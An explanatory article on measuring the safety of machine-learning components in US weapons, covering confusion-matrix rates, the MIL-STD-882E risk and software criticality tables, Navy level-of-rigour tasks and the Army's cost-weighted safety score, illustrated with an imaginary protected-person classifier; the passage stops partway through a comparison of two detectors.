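# Metrics and measures for the safety of machine-learning components in defence systems

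## What safety measurement has to establish before a defence system is released

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Engineers collect examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the component's outputs match those answers well enough. Armed forces use ML components to recognise targets, control vehicles and aircraft, and sort intelligence. Before a unit receives a system with an ML component, an authorised person must decide, based on evidence, that the whole system is safe enough to use.

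One imaginary example explains most of what follows. A weapon carries a camera and an image classifier that predicts whether each picture shows a protected person. A protected person is someone whom the law of war forbids a force to attack, such as a civilian, a medic or a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting. The developers gathered pictures, had people label them, and trained the classifier on them instead of writing rules for recognising a protected person.

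*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely. The auditors surveyed projects that included target-recognition weapons.

A measure is a quantity or grade obtained by observation, such as the classifier finding 180 of 200 protected persons. A metric is a measure with a defined calculation and a use in a decision, such as the percentage of protected persons the classifier finds in the sealed test set, which must be at least 99 before live firing is allowed. Verification means checking that a component meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the component suit the real use. Engineers' shorthand for the two, given in the National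 Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), is whether the system was built correctly and whether it was the right system to build. The classifier could pass verification at 99 percent but fail validation if every picture in the test set came from a desert and the weapon will be used in a city. In the release decision, an authority formally accepts the remaining risk and lets a system be used. The US Army calls its process for this materiel release.

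### Performance, reliability and safety

Component performance is how often a classifier gives the right answer on a stated set of pictures. Reliability is the probability that it keeps doing its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system that contains the classifier. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines safety as freedom from conditions that can kill, injure or sicken people or damage equipment, property or the environment. Such a condition is a hazard, and the harmful event it may lead to is a mishap. A classifier running on a laptop in an office has hardly any hazards until a person or another part of a system acts on its answers.

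The same classifier, with the same weights and test-set score, can cause different harm depending on the system that uses it. If it is shown a medic and reports that no protected person is in view, the consequences depend on what the system does with that report. In a tool that sorts yesterday's drone footage for analysts, someone looks at the picture late or never. In a weapon that fires unless the classifier reports a protected person, the medic dies. If the classifier can instead hold fire on a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the dangerous error is a false alarm, because reporting a protected person where there is none may kill the crew.

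Reliability and safety come apart as well. A classifier that meets its written requirement every day for ten years is reliable, and if the requirement was wrong the weapon is unsafe all the same. One that crashes twice a week may be quite safe, provided that the weapon locks whenever no answer arrives. (It would not be much of a weapon.)

### Counting a classifier's errors

The usual starting point is a confusion matrix, which counts how often each classifier output occurs with each true label. For example, a test might use 10,000 pictures, 200 of which contain a protected person. A "positive" is then a picture in which the classifier reports a protected person.

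| | Classifier reports a protected person | Classifier reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Protected person in view (200) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No protected person in view (9,800) | 490 false positives | 9,310 true negatives |

Four common rates come out of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (180 + 9,310) / 10,000, or 94.9 percent.
- Recall is the share of protected persons that the classifier finds: 180 / 200, or 90 percent.
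- Precision is the share of its "protected person" reports that are true: 180 / 670, or about 27 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pictures on which it raises an alarm: 490 / 9,800, or 5 percent.

Accuracy is the least useful figure here, although it is the one most people ask for. A system that always reports "none" would be right on 9,800 of the 10,000 pictures, which gives it 98 percent accuracy, higher than the classifier's, and a recall of zero. Protected persons are rare in this test, so the pictures without them dominate the total. Accuracy also counts a needless alarm and a missed medic as equal errors, even though the missed medic may be killed.

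Recall is closer to what matters for this weapon, but it also has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a report of a protected person. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. At the lowest threshold, the classifier reports a protected person in every picture, so recall is perfect but the weapon never fires.

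The rates also differ in how much they depend on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the weapon is moved to a town where half of all pictures contain a protected person, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, then in 10,000 pictures the classifier finds 4,500 protected persons, misses 500, and raises 250 false alarms. Precision rises from 27 to about 95 percent and accuracy falls slightly, to 92.5 percent, so neither figure gives much warning that the number of missed people has risen from 20 to 500. A test set has its own profile, whether or not anyone chose it.

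### The risk matrix and the people who sign

In MIL-STD-882E, risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, so an error rate alone does not measure risk. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. It is Marginal if it could cause at least one lost work day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million. Anything less severe is Negligible.

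Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. The table sets them against severity.

| Probability level | Example numerical bounds | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
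| D, Remote | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | cannot occur | – | – | – | – |

The numerical bounds come from an appendix of non-mandatory guidance. The binding text describes the levels in words (Remote is "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item"), though it adds that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Representative data are preferred where they exist, and each programme must document whatever numerical definitions it uses. Two features of the grid matter for weapons. Remote spans three powers of ten, so a thousandfold improvement can leave a hazard in the same row. A mishap that could kill someone also stays at Medium or above unless the hazard is eliminated (level F), which training, warnings and doctrine cannot achieve.

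The level of risk determines who can accept it. Under the US Department of Defense's instruction on engineering defence systems, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), only the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service, or that official's counterpart at department level can accept High risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the program manager may accept Medium and Low ones. A user representative of equivalent rank to the person signing must formally concur with every acceptance of a Serious or High risk. These steps must be completed before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the known hazard, and therefore before many tests as well as fielding. If mishap reports later show that the risk was higher than the programme thought, someone must accept it again.

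Suppose a protected person is in view in 2 percent of the imaginary weapon's engagements, the classifier misses one in ten of these people, and, pessimistically, every miss ends in a death. The probability of a fatal mishap is then 0.02 × 0.10, or 2 × 10⁻³ per engagement. On the grid, that probability is Occasional and a death is Catastrophic, so the risk is High. If a human operator catches nine in ten misses, the probability falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is Remote. The risk is then Serious, and an official one level lower can sign for it.

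That multiplication assumes that the operator and the classifier fail independently. They probably don't. Smoke that hides a medic from the classifier also hides the medic from the operator, so the true figure lies between the two figures. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in safety rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, puts the human error rate in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. It does not let analysts claim a mishap probability below level C if their main safeguard is a human action. Under that rule, the weapon would stay at Occasional on the standard's scale, and its risk would therefore stay at High, with or without an operator.

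Under the same Air Force rules, a hazard probability has no meaning without a period of exposure. The example's figure of two in ten thousand is per engagement. Over a service life of 1,000 engagements, the chance of at least one fatal mishap is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. That makes the probability Frequent and the risk High again, even though the weapon, the classifier and the operator are unchanged. The standard permits many measures of exposure (the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven), so a reader who sees "Remote" in a safety document first needs to know which one was used.

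Revision E dates from May 2012 and still applies, with one amendment, Change 1 of 27 September 2023. According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), Change 1 added civilian harm to the foreword and the definitions, and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples of what a programme must identify at the start. The risk tables are not on Hales's list of changes. The amendment matters for the medic because the standard now explicitly covers harm to civilians as well as the safety of the force's own people. A commercial catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is revision E with Change 1, as active and most current, and the Arnold rules of May 2026 still use it. The instruction on who signs also remains in force. It appears with no change or cancellation in *DoW Issuances*, the official list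 of the Department of War, as the department has been called since 2025.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision F would follow in increments if the group recommended it and the Pentagon's standardization council approved. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page lists AI and autonomy among the reasons the discipline has to develop further.

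Programmes may also tailor the matrix with formal approval, so "medium risk" can mean different levels of risk in different American safety files. Arnold, for example, uses Medium for risks that are Serious under the standard, and a group or division commander can accept them.

### The conditions in which the numbers hold

Every figure so far applies only under certain conditions. Engineers write these down as the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the weapon, the domain might be daylight, no smoke or fog, one model of camera, ranges from 300 to 1,500 metres, and open country. A recall of 90 percent inside that domain does not show what recall would be at dusk.

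Writing down a system's domain is easier than keeping the system inside it. The National Academies describe an ideal in which the system detects whether it is inside its domain and does not operate when it is outside. Their example is a car that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but checking for daylight and fog requires a camera and a vision system. If that vision system is itself a learned component, it makes mistakes too, so the check has the same weakness as the system it is meant to protect.

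A classifier can also perform worse than expected within its domain. Its measured error rates apply to the mix of pictures used in the test, and when the mix in use differs (distribution shift), performance can drop without any component breaking. The training pictures may have included few examples from part of the domain, or come from a simulator because the real scenes were rare or dangerous to photograph. Rare cases may also become common. Training achieves a low overall error rate partly by doing worse on unusual inputs, so a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital can make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans. The town in the earlier calculation was a mild case of distribution shift, because the calculation assumed that recall would stay the same after the move.

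Training pictures also leave out things that did not exist yet or that nobody thought to photograph. A learned classifier represents only the features of a picture that helped it during training. If a new kind of ambulance differs from known vehicles in a feature that never varied in the training pictures, the classifier cannot detect that it is new. This is a worse problem for a weapon than for a car, because an enemy has good reason to look for such gaps.

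### Why nobody can check the classifier line by line

With conventional software, a checker can find the lines of code that implement a requirement, such as that the gun must not fire while the safety pin is in, then read them and test the boundary cases. A machine-learning classifier also has code, but that code only multiplies and adds. Whether the classifier recognises a medic depends on its weights, and no group of weights corresponds to the requirement "do not overlook a medic".

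Safety is hard to establish partly because the requirements for a machine-learning component are often not written down. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for US naval aviation, Kroll and Berzins (2022) contrast traditional software, whose specification people define deductively and in advance, with AI systems, whose specification is often implicit or inferred from examples. They conclude that the usual verification methods may therefore not apply directly, which complicates the hazard analysis in MIL-STD-882. The National Academies note that it isn't clear how one would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image has a car in it. A protected person is even harder to specify, because a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is protected but was not protected ten minutes earlier, in the same uniform.

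So the labelled pictures serve as the specification, but an incomplete one, because nobody can collect every possible input. Any errors in the labels become errors in the specification. The pictures also contain patterns that nobody intended the system to learn. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A classifier trained on pictures in which every medic stood next to a white tent could likewise score very well on a test set from the same source, having learned mostly to recognise tents.

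Even when the test pictures are perfectly representative, the results are subject to sampling error. Finding 180 of 200 protected persons gives a recall of 90 percent, but by the usual 95 percent interval the true figure could lie anywhere from about 85 to 93 percent. Rare events require many more trials. If a mishap has probability *p* per trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a mishap is rarer than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mishap, and showing that it is rarer than one in a million, the threshold for Improbable, takes about three million. The trials must be independent and follow the operational profile. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, so a thousand of them count as far fewer than a thousand trials.

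The National Academies note that safety depends on a model giving similar answers to similar inputs, and that some learned models do this badly. Testers therefore cannot simply assume that a model will handle inputs that fall between their test pictures. Robustness is how far an input can change before the output becomes wrong, and for deep networks that distance can be very small. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best systems had not got much above 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to deliberate tampering. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for narrow classes of change, such as a bounded total alteration of the pixels, but they do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing, with the sample sizes just given.

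This makes the probability axis of the risk matrix hard to use for a learned component. Severity is no harder to judge than before, since a medic's death is Catastrophic whatever kind of software failed to detect the medic. But the programme often cannot establish the probability, at least not at the levels low enough to move a fatal hazard out of High or Serious. MIL-STD-882E lets analysts use the verbal descriptions when they lack data, but "unlikely, but possible" is a weak basis for signing off a risk if the only evidence is a few thousand pictures. Ordinary software raised a version of this problem long before ML, and for software the standard does not start from a failure probability. It grades each function by how severe a mishap it could cause and how much control it has, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do.

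## Grading the work instead of the failure rate: US weapons software

Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails because many identical pumps have already worn out. Software does not wear out, and a fault in it is present in every copy from the first day but causes a failure only when particular inputs trigger it. Developers also write most weapons software for a single application, so it has no record of earlier use from which to count failures. The Department of Defense therefore says in MIL-STD-882E that finding the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best", and that programmes cannot judge software risk by severity and probability alone.

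### From control to a list of tasks

A safety team lists the system's functions and identifies those that could contribute to a mishap (a functional hazard analysis). It then gives each of these a software control category from 1 to 5, according to how much the software can do before anyone or anything else can stop it. The category and the severity of the possible mishap determine the software criticality index, which also runs from 1 to 5. The table's four right-hand columns show the index.

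| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
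| 3, Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that bears on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

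The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the amount and depth of analysis and testing the developers must do. It does not measure risk, and a function with index 1 may be excellent.

| Index | Level-of-rigour tasks | Risk on record if the programme omits them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
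| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Under the last column, if a programme skips or never specifies the tasks for an index 1 function, the manager must either pay for them or seek formal acceptance of a High risk, which requires the signature of the service's top buying official. When the developers finish the tasks, the results go back into the ordinary risk assessment. An appendix suggests grading any defect by how many safeguards remain to stop it from causing a death. The risk is High if no independent interlock (a device that blocks the action) remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

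The standard's table of tasks has no detail on the documents and evidence that a programme should produce, as Smith noted in 2017 slides on the website of NDIA, a defence-industry association. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) fills the gap with a table of preferred tasks, which the buyer and developer may alter if both approve. According to the guide, the safety programme is likely to fall short of the requirements if the contract does not define the safety tasks. The level of rigour therefore depends partly on negotiation between an office that wants the weapon and a company that has to price the work.

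### One classifier, four ways to use it

The imaginary weapon with the protected-person classifier shows how much depends on the control category. A missed medic may die, so the severity is Catastrophic in every case.

| How the weapon uses the classifier | Category | Index | Analysis owed beyond requirements and architecture | Risk if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fires by itself unless the classifier reports a protected person | 1 | 1 | Design and code | High |
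| It fires after a few seconds unless the operator, alerted by the classifier, presses "hold" | 2 | 1 | Design and code | High |
| Only the operator can fire, and a second sensor and a human spotter can each reveal the medic independently | 3 | 2 | Design | Serious |
| Only the operator can fire, and the programme treats the classifier's report as background information | 4 | 3 | None | Medium |

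In every row, the classifier has the same weights and misses one protected person in ten. In the last three rows, a programme could truthfully describe it as advising an operator. The second row still gets the same index as the autonomous weapon, because an operator who receives no alert has no reason to press "hold".

The fourth row is hard to defend. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), both engineers at US Navy weapons centres, hold in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that software which supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard must be placed in category 3 or a stricter one. The dispute is over whether the classifier's report is "safety-critical" information, which belongs in category 3, or "safety-related" information, which belongs in category 4. A programme manager has some reason to prefer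 "safety-related", because category 4 requires less work, and if that work is not done, the manager can accept the resulting Medium risk without asking anyone more senior.

### Tasks with nothing to inspect

Index 1 requires analysis of the code, which for conventional software includes a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. If a line of code lets the gun fire only when the weapon is armed, the safety pin is out and the operator has pressed the trigger, testers must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four tests. A neural network's code contains hardly any decisions of this kind, so a few pictures can run every line of it even if none of them shows a medic.

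Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a programme probably cannot complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function. It must then record a High risk, however good the classifier is. Without new analysis techniques, they think it can avoid this only by making the possible mishap less severe or giving the software less control. A weapon's designers can seldom make the mishap less severe, so the engineers aim to reduce the software's control to category 3.

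Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, state more openly why involving a human in a function appeals to designers. They say it lowers the function's criticality, makes the code check unnecessary and removes the problem of how to evaluate the function. They break a mission into small tasks and colour a table by how well the machine and the person can each perform a task or support the other. They concede that the colours are subjective. In their example, the person gets a screen from which to watch the machine, check the recipient by eye, take over the controls or abort.

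An operator is a real safeguard if they have enough time, a separate view of the scene and the authority to refuse, but much less of one if they are looking at the same smoky picture as the classifier. Kroll and Berzins cite research in which people rated a machine's advice below a human's but followed it more often. They also describe how trained crews misread the signals from their own systems in the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner and a 2017 collision at sea involving the US destroyer *John S. McCain*. Their concern is whether the people involved would notice a failure and could stop its effects.

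The definitions of categories 2 and 3 require enough time and independent safeguards, so a strict review board could refuse to credit a token operator. Under MIL-STD-882E, training and procedures are also the weakest kind of protection, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could kill. But by claiming category 3, a team avoids a task it cannot perform, so it has a motive to overrate its operators.

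Category 3 does not remove the whole difficulty either, because index 2 still requires analysis of the design. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, one question the Navy's weapons-safety office wanted answered was what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

### What the Navy engineers proposed

That office, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, paid for the work. Nagy and Sivapragasam built it around a fictional programme assembled from real Navy research. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. A planning tool picks the robots and the routes. Near the destination an image-recognition network, trained on synthetic side views of the recipient, takes over the steering. (The talk of waypoints and seekers suggests that the packages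 stand in for warheads.)

The engineers accepted the grading and changed only what comes after it. A function gets the same severity, control category and index whether a programmer wrote it or a training procedure produced it. The function then scores one point if the developers build it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they build it from a sample of a larger population. Any score above zero makes it an "AI Type" function, which needs extra scrutiny. Practically every ML component will qualify, since a team that already knew every input and its correct output would not need ML.

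The extra tasks are mostly questions for the developers. The table groups the main ones with the evidence that an answer would yield.

| Subject | What the developers must answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need for ML | Could conventional code or an older, simpler algorithm do the job? Could a human or conventional hardware check the output? | The AI Type score and a written justification |
| Training data | Where do the data come from, and do the simulations match the mission? | A study tracing the data to the mission; counts of the situations that exist and those in the training set; an outside review |
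| Damaged inputs | Could a corrupted message from another subsystem mislead the model, and can the team find realistic examples to train on? | A yes or no, with an explanation |
| Training | Has the model learned its training examples too closely, or not well enough? | Comparison of its fit to the training set with its predictions on the test set |
| Choice of algorithm | Which algorithm performs best, and where are its limits? | An expected success rate and a comparison by k-fold cross-validation |

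In k-fold cross-validation, the team splits its data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. This produces a measurement, but much of the other evidence consists of explanations. None of the questions on the list has a pass mark, including the question of how much training data is enough.

The robots were also unfinished when the paper appeared. The engineers worked through their tables for one small part of the planner, a classifier with 17 input attributes and five classes. The exercise shows that a safety team can apply these questions to a real algorithm, but it does not show that the questions catch faults other reviews miss.

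Kroll and Berzins argue that a data-driven system lacks a written specification to verify against but is easier to validate, because evaluators can examine how the developers chose, labelled and measured the data. By that reasoning, the Navy's questions about data help with validation but cannot replace the missing code check.

The same assessment is more critical of performance scores, because cross-validation on held-out data gives an optimistic estimate of performance in the field and an average can hide poor results in one type of situation. Kroll and Berzins give the example of tools that predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. Doctors welcomed the tools at first, but they lost accuracy as staff changed over months and years, or did worse in a second hospital where care teams made and recorded decisions differently. Their developers could have given good answers to every question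 in the table when the tools first went into use.

For drones and driverless vehicles there is a more orderly version of the same approach. In 2024, Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, described the method of their employer, the contractor A-P-T Research. The level of rigour there decides how deeply a team carries out four analyses:

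- how the component's output reaches safety-critical functions
- whether limits keep the system inside its operational design domain
- where the data came from, and whether their quality and quantity suit the requirements
- how robust the model is, and how it handles hazardous and harmless inputs

The team then repairs the data or adds guardrails, usually conventional software that blocks outputs beyond set limits, and tests whether the fix worked. Any remaining risk goes to the wider safety programme.

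Devoid and Middendorf distrust error rates because even a slight change in the operating domain can shift a component's success rate considerably. They still allow a measured success rate in the risk assessment in some cases. They give no worked example and do not specify how deep an analysis must go at each level, so two contractors could both follow the process and do very different amounts of work.

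They also attribute much of the trouble to ML being nondeterministic, which is not quite right, because a trained classifier with fixed weights will normally give the same output every time for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can predict its output for a new image.

### What later guidance took up

The Navy questions grew into a formal list of fourteen level-of-rigour tasks, which Nagy (2022) set out in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*. The tasks cover five stages of development, and between four and nine apply at each stage. Nagy wanted nine of the tasks to go into an AI Development Plan that the contractor must deliver, so that the government has paid for the evidence and can demand it. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, gives the stages as requirements,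 architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The degree of confidence a programme needs determines which tasks it performs.

MIL-STD-882 itself has changed less, and revision E is still in force. Green recounts that the Air Force's materiel command drafted a revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on ML "woefully lacking". The draft brought ML into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index, the counterparts of the two steps above, were unfinished. According to DeLuca and Vega, the charter of the working group that took over the revision allowed it to recommend cancelling MIL-STD-882E in favour of a civilian standard.

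Other offices have worked on their own approaches. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the plans of the Army's aviation and missile safety office. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) describes how Navy researchers have tied levels of rigour to AMLAS, a British method for building a structured argument that an ML component is safe. The Navy restricts access to the task list. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for the whole Defense Department that also starts from explicit claims. In both the Navy approach and Jin and Kapusta's framework, a finished task serves as evidence for a stated claim rather than as an end in itself. This is an improvement because a reviewer can ask what a given task was supposed to prove.

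### Whether finished tasks make a weapon safer

Completed tasks are evidence of diligence, but the guidance in MIL-STD-882E states only that if a programme follows a sound process and finishes its tasks, the likelihood of software contributing to a mishap "may be reduced". It does not specify by how much. The assumption is at least plausible for conventional code, since a reviewer who reads the line about the safety pin can see that it is wrong. For machine learning, a reviewer may notice that a training data plan includes no recent ambulances, but cannot tell how many deaths the omission would cause or what else is missing.

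Suppose two teams complete the index 2 tasks with equal care, but one team's classifier finds 90 percent of protected persons and the other's finds 99 percent. The first misses ten times as many people. The required safety testing should reveal the difference, but the level of rigour sets no minimum detection rate, so both teams have met the requirements of their index. Whether the worse classifier goes forward depends on the programme's own requirements and its manager. In their table of interested parties, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the program manager as under pressure to meet the military requirement and as accepting the safety risk.

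Defenders of the approach can reply that a numerical claim may be no better founded. The 99 percent holds only for the mix of pictures in the test. Green repeats a lesson from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. If a programme has 3,000 pictures and writes a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in its safety file, that figure rests mostly on assumption, because 3,000 pictures are too few to demonstrate so low a rate. An honest account of what the engineers examined is less likely to mislead the person who signs, and it is available much earlier, while the design can still change.

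This is a good argument against trusting weak numbers, but it doesn't show that the tasks work. The reply also omits that a numerical claim is far easier to refute than a claim that a team analysed its design thoroughly. If a team claims 90 percent recall in daylight, anyone with a few hundred new daylight pictures of protected persons can check whether the figure is badly wrong.

The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on how often the component fails. A fault that kills once in a million engagements will not show up in any feasible test, so most of the available evidence will be careful work on the data and the interlocks. If a classifier misses one medic in ten, a modest test will show it, and no record of careful work should outweigh that result. In 2021 Nagy and Miller wrote that ML identifies objects with 90 percent success in many cases, which they said is not good enough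 for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple. Errors that frequent are easy to measure, so a release authority has little excuse for accepting a list of finished tasks without a measured error rate.

The Navy engineers partly shared this view. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compared an ML system to a person in training for a critical job, and argued that in both cases the employer has to define a likelihood of success. They did not suggest what that likelihood should be for a weapon, or how to weigh a missed medic against a false alarm.

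## The US Army's cost-weighted safety score and its route to materiel release

The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns, ammunition and the systems that aim them, has funded research on how to measure learned components. One result is the safety score, a version of accuracy in which each kind of answer counts in proportion to its cost. Once somebody has assigned a cost to a missed medic and to a needless hold, the score can combine both in a single number.

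The Center began with materiel release, the last approval a weapon needs. In *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, Schumeg (2022), a software quality engineer at the Center, described it as the critical path for getting AI into the field. Schumeg thought materiel release would need new ways to analyse and certify training data, and that the level of rigour would have to change to fit the way developers build AI.

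The same year, the Department of Defense published the Center's request in a call for small companies working with universities. The call tied the work to Army Regulation 770-3, which governs materiel release, and listed the obstacles to release. Engineers cannot see how a model reaches a decision. They may be unable to get the training data for a model someone else built, or to find out what a reused model learned earlier. They also had no validated process for certifying any model.

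The call set out three phases. Phase I had to produce a report proposing metrics and explaining how useful each was for reducing risk. Phase II had to turn the metrics into a documented process and demonstrate it in a pilot, with techniques for projects that don't yet have detailed requirements. Phase III was to deliver a product for assessing data and models before anyone builds them into a weapon.

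*Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023) reports that two teams won six-month Phase I contracts. OptTek Systems, a Colorado optimisation software company, worked with the University of Alabama in Huntsville on explicit measurements: the safety score, measures of data quality, and searches for inputs that make a model fail. Applied Research in Acoustics, a Virginia company, and its university partner worked on data cards and model cards. A data card is a form on which developers record where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it lacks. A model card records similar information about a trained model, including its intended use and known limits.

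A data card could show that every picture came from a desert, which no score computed on those pictures can do. But a reviewer cannot determine from two well-kept cards which of two classifiers would kill fewer medics. That comparison requires error counts and some view of how bad each error is.

### The formula and its weights

The safety score comes from computer security. Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models* for software that detects network intruders, because they found that accuracy and similar metrics do not necessarily reflect the risk of using a model. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues (2024) extended it to armaments in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*. The Armaments Center and both halves of the OptTek team wrote that paper.

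Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, writes the formula out. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, and a weight w for each, it is:

safety score = (wTP·TP + wTN·TN) / (wTP·TP + wTN·TN + wFP·FP + wFN·FN)

An expert estimates the loss that each of the four outcomes causes, then divides each loss by the sum of all four to get weights that add up to 1. The score ranges from 0 for a classifier that is always wrong to 1 for one that makes no errors. If all four weights are equal, the score is the same as accuracy. Dividing by the sum doesn't change the score, because the sum cancels out of the formula, so the examples below use the raw losses.

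Werner and colleagues assign a cost even to correct answers because every outcome leads the weapon to do something or show something to a user, and either can carry a hazard. For example, a gun that correctly fires at a legitimate target still throws fragments.

Werner and colleagues accept accuracy as an adequate measure for a model on its own. Once a weapon acts on the model's outputs, they want the score's weights to be based on the hazards of that particular weapon. The same classifier should therefore score differently in different systems.

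To avoid depending on an expert's opinion for the costs, they suggest using two existing Army measures. One is the severity scale in MIL-STD-882E. Petty gives a mapping, which he labels notional, for a classifier that looks for targets: 0.90 for a false positive (Catastrophic), 0.09 for a false negative (Critical), 0.009 for a true positive (Marginal) and 0.001 for a true negative (Negligible). Each step is roughly tenfold, similar to those between the standard's dollar thresholds.

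The standard doesn't require those numbers, though. Its categories rank harms without specifying how many times worse one is than the next, so turning a category into a weight still depends on the expert's opinion. The top category, Catastrophic, also includes both a death and the loss of a $10 million vehicle. If a false alarm could cause a needless hold that lets an enemy destroy such a vehicle, it would get the same weight as a missed medic.

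The other basis for the weights is the system's failure definition and scoring criteria, the document that defines which test incidents count as reliability failures. It sorts failures into system aborts, failures of an essential function and failures of a non-essential one. Weights based on it measure how much a classifier's errors interfere with the mission, which for a weapon can differ sharply from how many people those errors kill. A false alarm that stops the gun from firing is a mission failure, but failing to recognise a medic might not count as one if the criteria only cover whether the gun fired when it should have. A programme could calculate a score on each basis, but it would have to keep the two scores separate.

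### Two detectors that are both 98 percent accurate

Suppose two companies each offer a detector for the imaginary weapon. A positive again means that a protected person is present, and 500 of the test's 10,000 cases are positive.

| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected persons found (true positives) | 490 | 310 |
| Protected persons missed (false negatives) | 10 | 190 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 190 | 10 |
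| Cases correctly reported clear (true negatives) | 9,310 | 9,490 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |

Each detector makes 200 mistakes. Most of A's are needless holds and most of B's are missed people.

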